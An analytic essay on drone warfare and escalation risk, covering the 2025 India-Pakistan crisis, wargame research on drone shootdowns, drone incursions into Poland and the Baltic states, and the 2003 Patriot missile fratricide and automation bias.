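Pakistan's information minister said the country had downed 77 Indian drones and called them all Harops, according to The Express Tribune's *Number of Indian drones downed by Pakistan reaches 77* (2025). The wreckage suggests a mix of types, including decoys.

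In the early hours of 10 May both sides turned to missiles, and each says the other did so first. Indian media reported that air defences had intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile near the town of Sirsa around midnight. According to the official Indian briefing, in a transcript from the Embassy of India in Hanoi (2025), Pakistan attacked Indian air bases with high-speed missiles from 1:40 a.m. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), a study for the British think tank BASIC, gives the same time for the start of India's missile strikes on Pakistani bases. In Dawn's *TIMELINE* (2026), the Indian strikes came first and prompted Pakistan's. Clary doubts that either government could have been sure which side had acted last.

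India struck at least eleven sites that night. Satellite images show cratered runways and damaged hangars, but not enough damage to put the bases out of action. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles and a larger Turkish-made attack drone, the Yiha-III. India acknowledged limited damage at four air bases, and no public image shows serious damage.

### How the ceasefire came

On 8 May US Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". But the next day he telephoned Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, after receiving what officials described to CNN as alarming intelligence. Nobody has said publicly what the intelligence was. The Wall Street Journal later reported signs that India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile. Clary also considers two other possibilities, preparations for Pakistani missile launches and a change in the readiness of Pakistan's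 nuclear forces. The warning came before the strikes on the air bases.

Early on 10 May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and apparently persuaded him to seek a ceasefire. At about the same time, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled.

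The two armies settled the terms over a hotline between their directors-general of military operations. The Pakistani officer called at 9:15 a.m. Indian time but got no answer. The official explanation was that his counterpart was in a meeting. They spoke briefly at 1:15 p.m. and agreed at 3:30 p.m. to stop fighting at 5 p.m. President Trump announced the ceasefire before India did and credited American mediation. India insists that the two sides arranged it between themselves.

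### What a Harop can do by itself

The Harop can stay in the air for nine hours. *HAROP* (2025), a brochure from its manufacturer, IAI, says that it can search an area its operators have chosen, find and identify a target with its cameras, plan a route and dive, without prior intelligence about where the target is. A person at a remote control station supervises it and can abort the attack. The brochure calls this "human-in-the-loop", but in the Pentagon's terms that person is "on the loop". An earlier IAI statement is closer to the stricter meaning of "in the loop" because it describes a control shelter from which an operator can order an attack as well as abort it.

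The Harpy gives people less control than the Harop. Its operators choose the area, and the weapon attacks a radar it detects there. According to Mönch's *Operational Loitering Munition for Naval Applications*, IAI has described the Harpy as autonomous and the Harop as having a man in the loop. The difference may be smaller than the marketing suggests, because Airforce Technology says the Harop also has an anti-radar homing system, although the 2025 brochure lists only cameras.

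No public evidence shows which mode Indian crews used for the Harop, and, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya, wreckage alone is unlikely to reveal it. The Harpy matters more for the question of autonomy. If India fired Harpys at Pakistani radars, as the Indian news agency ANI reported and some of the debris suggests, then autonomous weapons were probably used in combat between two nuclear powers more than a year before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. The Harpys would have chosen only among radars in an area that people had picked. Nothing suggests that Pakistan's drones chose their own targets.

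### Drones as a lower rung

Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder. Herman Kahn, who popularised the image, counted 44 rungs up to all-out nuclear war. The argument for drones is that they add a rung below crewed air strikes. A leader whose public demands revenge can send drones without risking a pilot's death or capture. The other side can shoot them down, claim a success and stop there. In wargames, players have tended to retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crew.

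Much of what happened on 8 and 9 May fits this argument. India described its first drone attack as a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Two days of drone raids caused very few reported casualties, although some drones flew over Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities. Artillery and small-arms fire along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, killed more than 50 people over the four days and may have caused most of the deaths in the conflict.

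The previous crisis, in 2019, offers a rough comparison. After a bombing killed 40 Indian paramilitaries, each country sent crewed aircraft to strike the other's territory. Neither had many of the drones it would use in 2025, when crewed aircraft stayed on their own side of the border. Drones were part of the reason they stayed back, but each air force also feared the other's air defences, and India now had missiles that could reach deep into Pakistan from Indian airspace.

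Drones gave the two countries a less escalatory way to fight, which also allowed some time for diplomacy. If Pakistan had wanted to answer the strikes of 7 May without drones, it would have had to choose between shelling, crewed aircraft and missiles. Rubio spoke to both governments during the two days of drone raids, but the United States made little use of that time until it became alarmed.

Governments can also take more risks when they have a cheap, limited option. McClafferty, who interviewed 30 former officials, officers and experts from both countries, concludes that each side thought it could control the escalation and so felt freer to use conventional force. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox, in which both sides feel safer fighting below the nuclear level because neither expects a nuclear war. Many Pakistani experts reject this description of their country's policy.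 Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons against a large conventional attack so that India will not feel safe fighting at lower levels.

### How the drones led towards the air bases

On 7 May India deliberately avoided striking Pakistan's armed forces. The next morning it used drones for its first acknowledged strikes on Pakistani military targets away from the Line of Control. India could say that Pakistan had already attacked Indian bases, but the drones still made it easier for India to exceed a limit it had set a day earlier.

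India's choice of targets also mattered, because each air-defence radar it destroyed made a later air strike less dangerous for Indian pilots. Clary thinks the drone attacks may have weakened Pakistan's defences by damaging equipment and by making crews reluctant to switch their radars on. On 10 May India reportedly sent decoys and Harops along with its missiles, so by then the drones were supporting a larger attack instead of replacing one. In the simple model of striking first, they reduced the harm that an attacker could expect to suffer. A government that is losing its radars also has a reason to act before it loses more, although there is no evidence that Pakistan fired its missiles for this reason.

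Because Pakistan's government had told its people that it sent no drones on the night of 7 May, India's reply looked to them like an unprovoked second attack. The Pakistani military's spokesman said India had "lost the plot", and some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their country should already have hit back. The government had earned no credit at home for its secret raid, so it still needed to retaliate openly. On 9 May the spokesman rejected calls for restraint and said that India "should take a hit".

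India also cites drones to explain the last step, its strikes on Pakistani air bases. Air Marshal A.K. Bharti said that after "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones, the leadership decided to strike "where it would hurt". This is the best evidence that drones failed as a lower rung on the escalation ladder, because raids that did almost no damage still became a reason for hitting air bases. But Bharti was justifying the strikes after the event. India's air force had probably lost several jets three days earlier and had its own reasons to want a success, and India says that Pakistani missiles were already in the air.

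The drones probably delayed the missile exchange by two days and then made it easier for India to carry out. They do not explain why the crisis became so severe, because India had struck deep inside Punjab before the drone raids began, and missiles and aircraft did nearly all the visible damage to military equipment and bases.

McClafferty considers India's missile strike on the Nur Khan base the crisis's greatest risk of inadvertent escalation. The base lies near Pakistan's capital and a little over a kilometre from the offices of the Strategic Plans Division, which handles nuclear planning. One retired Indian officer told McClafferty that the location was a message that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Others said that India had not meant to threaten nuclear facilities. American officials reportedly feared that Pakistan would see the strike as a threat to its nuclear command. The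 risk would have been much the same whether a person or a machine guided the missiles.

Rounds of drone attacks came roughly half a day apart, which gave leaders time to meet, brief the press and take telephone calls, so the crisis bore little resemblance to a flash war. McClafferty judges that the escalation was mainly deliberate. But a crew firing at hundreds of small drones could have hit an airliner by accident. Indian officers showed flight-tracking data for one that had landed in Lahore during an air-defence alert, and accused Pakistan of using civilian flights as a shield.

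### Forces and doctrine since the ceasefire

Both governments concluded that their approach had worked. Two days after the ceasefire, Modi said that India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail", and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Pakistan rejects this policy as a "new normal" and says its counterstrikes proved that it can match India without using nuclear weapons. If both act on these beliefs, India may start the next crisis with a heavier strike and Pakistan may respond faster. One of McClafferty's interviewees expected the next confrontation to begin "from where [India and Pakistan] left it on May 10th".

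India has been adding drones to both its air force and its army. The air force was already buying small loitering munitions when the fighting ended, according to a Janes headline in *Newspaper Clippings* (2025), a digest from DRDO, the Indian defence ministry's research organisation. In July 2025 the army chief announced that every infantry battalion would have a drone platoon. These platoons are mainly for ground combat, but they would put many more drones along the Line of Control, where shelling already starts easily.

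Pakistan's most visible change has been in missiles. In August 2025 it announced an Army Rocket Force Command and unveiled the Fatah-IV, a ground-launched cruise missile. Janes reported that the command carried out a training launch of the Fatah-IV in May 2026 and has probably begun to deploy the Fatah-II, the longer-range of the two ballistic missiles that Pakistan said it had fired in 2025. The emphasis on missiles makes sense because Pakistan's drones achieved little. The warhead on the Yiha-III drone is probably no more than a tenth the size of a BrahMos missile's, and India's defences stopped most of what Pakistan sent.

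Pakistan's drone raids in 2025 did very little damage, which weakens the case for drones as a stable lower rung on the escalation ladder. A drone raid can satisfy a government under pressure only if its public and generals think it hurt the enemy enough. Pakistan's commanders may therefore prefer to begin with missiles next time, which would give India far less time to work out what was coming.

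## Shooting down uncrewed aircraft, from Iran in 2019 to Poland in 2025

India and Pakistan could shoot at each other's drones in May 2025 without killing any crew. Analysts disagree about whether that makes war less likely. Leaders who risk no lives may use force more readily, but they may also feel less need to retaliate when they lose only a machine.

### The political cost of using force

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes war politically easier, as Altmann and Sauer also thought. Deaths among a country's own troops turn its public against a war, so a government that expects few deaths has less reason to hold back. A war of aggression against a much weaker enemy causes less trouble at home. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more frequent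 low-level fighting between powers of similar strength, which could grow into a larger conflict.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Better engineering therefore does not solve the problem, because a more capable machine can replace more soldiers. They also expect countries that cannot inflict casualties on a machine army to turn to terrorism and assassination.

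Remotely piloted drones could have most of these effects too. Autonomy matters mainly for scale, because a force that needs several operators for each small drone cannot replace an army.

The paper offers little direct evidence that governments behave this way. In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) cites studies in which American presidents, officials and members of the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. He also notes research suggesting that the public cares more about a war's aims and chances of success than about casualties. If that research is right, removing the soldiers would change less than Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear.

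### What officers did when they lost a drone

Lin-Greenberg accepts that states use drones more often than crewed aircraft, but he thinks they react more mildly when they lose a drone. He calls this "remote-controlled restraint". He argues that a government that has lost only a machine sees less need to damage the enemy's forces to prevent further losses. He also expects it to be less angry, and so less inclined to take big risks.

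He tested the idea with 28 people with US military experience, whom he divided at random into seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis. The scenario involved two invented countries: Dakastan, an American ally, and its hostile neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12, a similarly capable plane whose crew of four had all died.

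None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, a show of force, a higher state of alert or fighter escorts for later flights. Players joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel on one of the teams that lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Two of those teams chose to strike Katunian military facilities, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

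Seven games are too few for ordinary statistics, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but the result would be surprising if the type of aircraft made no difference. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes whether the aircraft they lost was crewed or uncrewed, random assignment had only a 1 in 35 chance of giving the crewed scenario to exactly those three.

The games also cannot separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of having people on board, because they compared shootdowns that killed the crew with shootdowns of uncrewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg addressed this by surveying 158 US military officers, who chose a response on a five-point scale from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. The survey varied both the type of aircraft and the pilot's fate. Officers favoured a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of an uncrewed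 one, even when the pilot had been rescued.

The survey leaves some doubts. All the participants were American, and most real decisions of this kind belong to politicians, who may worry more about public opinion. No opposing team could shoot down a second drone, and the one in the scenario was a model that players considered nearly disposable. The teams still did not treat its loss as trivial. They worried that doing nothing would invite attacks on crewed aircraft, and one threatened to use force next time.

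In October 2015 Turkey shot down an apparently Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Moscow publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The loss of a drone is easier to ignore partly because no captured pilot appears on television.

### Iran and the American Global Hawk

On 20 June 2019 an Iranian missile destroyed an RQ-4 Global Hawk, an unarmed US Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Iran said the drone had been over Iranian territory, while the United States said it had been in international airspace. Relations between the two countries were already bad. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement the year before and reimposed sanctions, and six oil tankers had been attacked near Iran since May, according to Drone Wars' *Global Hawk Down* (2019).

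President Trump at first played the incident down, as Cloud (2019) reports in *Trump downplays Iranian shootdown of U.S. surveillance drone*. He found it hard to believe that Iran had meant to do it and suggested that someone foolish was responsible. He also said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been on board.

The United States nevertheless prepared to strike three sites in Iran that night. Trump said the next day that he had stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due to begin, according to the Texas radio station KETR. He had asked how many people would die and was told about 150, which he considered "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". It is unclear how close the attack was. Anonymous sources disagreed about whether aircraft were already in the air or the operation was still in early planning. In a television interview quoted by Euronews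 (2019), Trump said the deaths would have followed within half an hour of his go-ahead, which suggests that he had not yet given it. The United States carried out a cyberattack on Iran instead.

Trump's explanation is close to Lin-Greenberg's theory, since he weighed 150 lives against a machine. But none of the wargame teams that lost a drone proposed an airstrike, while the US government came fairly close to launching one. One reason for the difference may be that a Global Hawk costs about 30 times as much as a Predator. Trump's reasoning also depended on how many Iranians would die, so he might have approved a plan that was expected to kill nobody. A president who wanted to avoid war for other reasons could also have cited the lack of a crew to justify restraint.

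The drone's lack of a crew may have affected Iran's decision too. An Iranian air commander claimed that an American military plane with people on board had also been in sight. If that is true, Iran shot down the aircraft whose loss was less likely to start a war. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg similarly found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft.

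Autonomy had little to do with any of this. The Global Hawk carried no weapons and so had no targets to select.

### More clashes, but milder ones

Simmons-Edler and colleagues are mainly concerned with a government's willingness to start a conflict, while Lin-Greenberg's experiments measure how it responds to losing an aircraft, so both can be right. In the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says both that states are willing to send drones into disputes and that they are less likely to retaliate when they lose them.

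The risk of war depends on how these effects combine. If a state flies *f* missions near a rival, the rival shoots down a share *s* of them, and the first state answers a share *r* of those losses with a strike, the expected number of strikes is *f* × *s* × *r*. Removing the crew probably raises *f* and *s* but lowers *r*.

| Aircraft | Missions (*f*) | Share shot down (*s*) | Share of losses that lead to strikes (*r*) | Expected strikes |
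|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 100 | 1% | 30% | 0.3 |
| Uncrewed | 400 | 5% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Uncrewed, flown more often | 1,000 | 5% | 1% | 0.5 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a wargame about a single loss cannot settle the argument. In the second row, drones make strikes less likely, even though the rival shoots down 20 of them instead of one crewed plane. In the third row, each loss is as unlikely to lead to a strike as in the second, but the state still launches more strikes than it would with crewed aircraft.

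The shares may also change over time. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses eventually, especially from a country with few drones. *r* covers only a state's response to losing its own machine, which leaves out the other side's response if that machine kills someone, and cases where a government cites drone raids to justify a larger attack, as India did.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want states to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield, so that a state that starts a war still risks its own people's lives. In the model, that would lower *f* but raise *r*. It would probably discourage a long war of choice, but in a dispute like the one with Iran, Americans would have died in the aircraft.

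### Russian drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, Russian drones flew into Poland in larger numbers than ever before. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament the next day that there had been 19 violations of Polish airspace, according to the Polish government's *Poland Moves to Invoke NATO Article 4 After Airspace Violation* (2025). He later spoke of 21 drones. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) reports that investigators eventually found that more than 30 had come down in Poland. Most were Gerberas, a cheap Russian model that can carry explosives or serve as a decoy, and most of them were unarmed.

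Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three drones, and nobody was hurt. A missile that a Polish or allied F-16 had fired at a drone destroyed part of a house in the village of Wyryki, according to PCh24.pl's *Zeszłoroczny atak dronów niewyjaśniony. Prokuratura umorzyła śledztwo* (2026). Early reports had blamed a drone for the damage.

Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which members can invoke when they feel threatened. Two days later NATO announced Eastern Sentry, a mission to strengthen air defences from Finland to Bulgaria. Tusk said the incursion was far more dangerous than earlier ones but saw "no reason to claim that we are in a state of war". Russia denied targeting Poland and disputed that the drones were its own, which left it little basis for retaliating over their loss.

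Liang (2025), in *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*, also reports that three crewed Russian MiG-31 combat aircraft spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace later that month. Estonia asked for Article 4 consultations too, but NATO did not shoot at the jets. This fits the idea that states are more willing to fire when nobody is on board. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the jets were passing through on their way to Kaliningrad, whereas the drones had flown well into Poland.

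Governments disagreed about Russia's intent. Foreign minister Radosław Sikorski said that Polish and NATO air forces had concluded the drones "did not veer off course" (*Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*, 2025). Tusk pointed out that many had come straight from Belarus, unlike the occasional strays that had crossed from Ukraine. The head of the Belarusian general staff blamed Russian and Ukrainian jamming and said that his forces had shot down some of the lost drones. Trump said "It could have been a mistake" (DW, 2025), and Tusk replied that it was not.

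After a year of investigation, Polish prosecutors closed the case in October 2026 because they could not establish who had steered the drones or who had ordered them into Poland. They did find the launch sites, in three Russian border regions and occupied Ukraine. Some of the drones also contained Polish SIM cards, according to Fakti.bg's *Poland drops case of drones with Polish SIM cards*. The cards suggest that someone expected the drones to come within range of Polish mobile networks, but those networks also reach a little way into Ukraine. Closing the case does not clear Russia, because the prosecutors were looking for individuals they could charge and most of the file is secret. But it does show that wreckage and flight paths can prove little about intent, even when the launch sites are known.

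NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion dangerous and unacceptable "whether intentional or not" (Mohammed, 2025, *NATO launches new mission to protect eastern flank*). That allowed NATO to reinforce its defences without having to prove what Russia intended. Retaliation would be harder to justify in the same way, since striking a launch site because of a navigation error would be a serious mistake.

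### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

Ukrainian drones caused the most trouble in the Baltic states in 2026. Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, and some of its drones ended up in NATO countries. In late March they reached Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia within about 48 hours, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). One hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga. An Estonian general was fairly confident that it had carried explosives. The strike injured nobody and did not interrupt the power supply.

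Officials think Russian electronic warfare was the likely cause. Russian transmitters block satellite navigation signals or broadcast false ones, which can make a drone miscalculate its position and fly off course. Small errors also add up on flights of up to 1,000 kilometres. Nobody outside Russia knows whether its forces steer the drones into NATO territory on purpose or only push them away from the ports.

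In May a Romanian fighter on a NATO mission shot down a Ukrainian drone 14 minutes after it entered Estonia. Ukraine apologised and accused Russia of redirecting Ukrainian drones, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). Estonia also blamed Russia. In August an Italian fighter shot down another drone over Latvia. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones entered Baltic airspace on the night of 10 November, and that NATO jets twice failed to shoot one down over Lithuania. Later that month Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, but it returned without identifying the intruder, according to Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026).

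None of these incidents led to fighting between states, which is what Lin-Greenberg's theory would predict. But Latvia's government resigned in May over its handling of the incursions. After seeing that, neighbouring governments may react more strongly to the next drone, even if they are fairly sure that nobody sent it there deliberately.

### Ordered, misdirected or faulty

A government that finds a foreign drone in its airspace has to consider whether someone ordered it there, jamming pushed it off course, or it malfunctioned. If the drone had a pilot on board, controllers could call the pilot on the radio, and investigators could question a pilot who landed or ejected.

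Governments have used this doubt to excuse incidents and to accuse other states. Trump suggested that Iran had made a mistake in 2019, when he was reluctant to attack it, and that Russia had in 2025, when Poland wanted a firm response. Baltic governments quickly accepted that Ukraine's drones had strayed, although at least one probably carried explosives. Poland, by contrast, treated a group of mostly unarmed Russian drones as a deliberate provocation. Russian media claimed that the Baltic states had let Ukraine use their airspace for attacks, which would make the stray Ukrainian drones evidence of NATO's complicity.

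The governments' conclusions generally matched what they already thought of the sender, but politics does not explain all of these judgements. Ukraine admitted that the drones were its own and apologised, and a few drones that come down near their intended target are easier to explain as an accident than 30 spread across Poland.

There is no sign that any of the drones in Poland or the Baltic states chose its own target. An autonomous drone could also do something unexpected while its software was working as designed, and even its operators might not know what had happened. If the drone had no radio link, like the Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia, its operators could not warn a neighbouring country that it was coming or call it back.

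Onboard terrain images like those in the Molniyas would prevent some of these incidents, because false satellite signals could not lead the drone astray. They would also make jamming a less believable excuse when a drone did cross a border. But software that selects targets would make a stray drone more dangerous. If a drone flying to fixed coordinates loses its way, it will crash more or less at random, but one that searches for fuel tanks could find and attack some in Estonia.

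A government may also be less willing to forgive a mistake by a machine. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, asked American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed US troops. The experts thought retaliation more justified when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved. So people who show restraint after losing a machine may not do so when a machine kills someone. An apology that blames the software could make matters worse, although the experts were answering a survey and faced no real risk of war.

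A third party could exploit the confusion. Poland's defence minister has warned that Russia has many captured Ukrainian drones and could use them against Poland under a false flag. Russia's northern neighbours have tightened security around dams, power plants and gas facilities for fear of the same thing, according to LBC's *Nato jets scrambled as alliance forced to shoot down 'Russian suicide drone'*. Each drone that strays in by accident makes such a deception more believable, because people have become used to Ukrainian drones arriving this way.

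Polish pilots have had to fly close enough to see a target before firing on it in peacetime. In September 2026 a deputy defence minister announced that radar data alone would be enough for objects coming from the direction of Russia, according to the Bulgarian report *Русия е използвала полски SIM-карти в дроновете, нахлули в Полша миналата есен* (2026). The change will save time against drones and missiles, but it also removes a visual check that could show a pilot that the target has a crew. Lin-Greenberg's findings suggest that a state which lost a crew this way would respond much more harshly than one that lost a drone.

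## The Patriot missile accidents of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews relying on radar data alone shot down two allied aircraft they mistook for missiles, killing three aircrew. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station. Its computers track objects in the air, classify each one and show its classification as a symbol on a screen. The battery has a semi-automatic mode, in which a human must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires at whatever meets its criteria unless someone stops it.

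In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot took over Safeguard's logic but works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, wrote his account for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

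### The British Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London). As it began to descend, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The system sent a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, but it received no answer. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They fired, and the missile killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

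The British inquiry found a series of failures behind that minute:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. It had passed a check before take-off, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew of the fault.
- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded.
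- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider picture of what was flying.
- The Tornado followed the published route home, which planners had drawn up without allowing for the Patriots' positions.

The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the jet's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. But the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed their rules and not been negligent.

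### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. The pilot believed he was attacking an Iraqi air-defence system. It is unclear how long he had to decide.

Another F-16 pilot, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, said Patriot radars had regularly been locking on to American jets. He was glad that the attack had hurt no one and that one fewer radar could now target him. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. The official summaries do not mention this, but if it is true, the pilot who attacked the battery was responding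 to an unsupervised machine.

Of the three incidents, this small-scale case of pre-emption between allies comes closest to what Altmann and Sauer feared, because each side's equipment gave the other a reason to shoot.

### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado accident, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would fire until someone had checked again and switched a launcher to ready.

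Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala when Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, relied partly on unnamed sources for his account in *Blue On Blue* (2004). He writes that the display gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position, and that several batteries appeared to be tracking the same missile. The crew had only seconds to react. They could have called up the target's speed to tell whether it was a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors were already leaving the launchers.

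Hawley says nobody had meant to fire yet. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order was in effect a command to fire. The precaution that commanders had introduced after the first accident therefore contributed to the second.

In Hawley's account, the missile on the screen was a false track created by electromagnetic interference, and the interceptor, searching for a target with its own seeker, found White's jet. US Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), says instead that operators mistook the jet itself for a missile and that the command centre ordered the launch. Investigators may never be able to settle which account is right because, according to Riggs,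 none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

Riggs watched false tracks appear on Patriot screens in Kuwait before the invasion. The crew of a battery in Jordan had seen them too, but the Army later admitted in an internal report that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The cause of the false tracks is less certain than their existence. Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries close together had picked up each other's radar signals, and that their computers might then have created false targets and matched them to real aircraft nearby.

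### A wrong picture from working parts

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three weaknesses. First, the signals used to identify friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as they had in many exercises. Second, Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

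With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very accurate system will often be wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose the software recognised every real missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over the campaign it would raise nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third would be false. American Patriots actually fired at eleven targets, two of which were friendly aircraft.

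Apart from the Tornado's identification equipment, most of the parts worked roughly as designed. In the Tornado case, the software applied its criteria, the crew followed their rules and the pilot flew the published route. In the F/A-18 case, according to Central Command, two batteries and a command centre each reported a missile, and each report made the other two more confident.

Three matching reports are strong evidence only if they are independent, and the operators had no way of knowing whether they were. If each source is wrong one time in 100 for unrelated reasons, all three will be wrong together one time in a million. If the same interference or software flaw can cause errors in all three, they may be wrong together almost as often as one of them alone.

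Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that human mistakes are less dangerous than software faults because thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. This is one of the main arguments for keeping people involved, but it is weaker when they all rely on the same software, because their errors can then match too. Scharre treats the Patriot shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are rare but inevitable in complex systems where one fault quickly sets off the next.

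The Patriot accidents happened within one coalition, without the runaway feedback between the algorithms of opposing forces that a flash war would involve. Those forces would also be trying to deceive each other, and they could not share what they knew afterwards.

### Automation bias and the lack of time

The shootdowns have become the standard military example of automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) classes them as errors of commission because the crews followed a machine's wrong advice.

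Kahn and colleagues blame the Army more than the individuals. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, its training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged trust in the system. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 war, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

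Automation bias explains less about the Tornado shootdown than people often assume. The bias is easiest to see when someone ignores evidence that the machine is wrong, and the Patriot crew had almost no such evidence. A more sceptical crew would still have seen an object descending towards them that did not answer their signal.

Time may have mattered more. On the night White died, another Patriot battery, about 100 miles to the south, displayed the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that the battery's officers were ordered to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the jet survived. They had the same kind of equipment as the crew that killed White, but they were farther back and so had more time to check the data.

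A supervisor with a few seconds can only accept or reject what is on the screen, and rejecting a correct warning could kill the crew. A few minutes would allow time to call another unit, check a different sensor or watch whether the object keeps behaving like a missile. The general who asked for Hawley's help after the war described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," and people are also slow to take charge after watching a machine work for a long time.

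### What Stanislav Petrov could do

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Moscow feared retaliation. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors. Instead, he correctly reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite system's false alarm.

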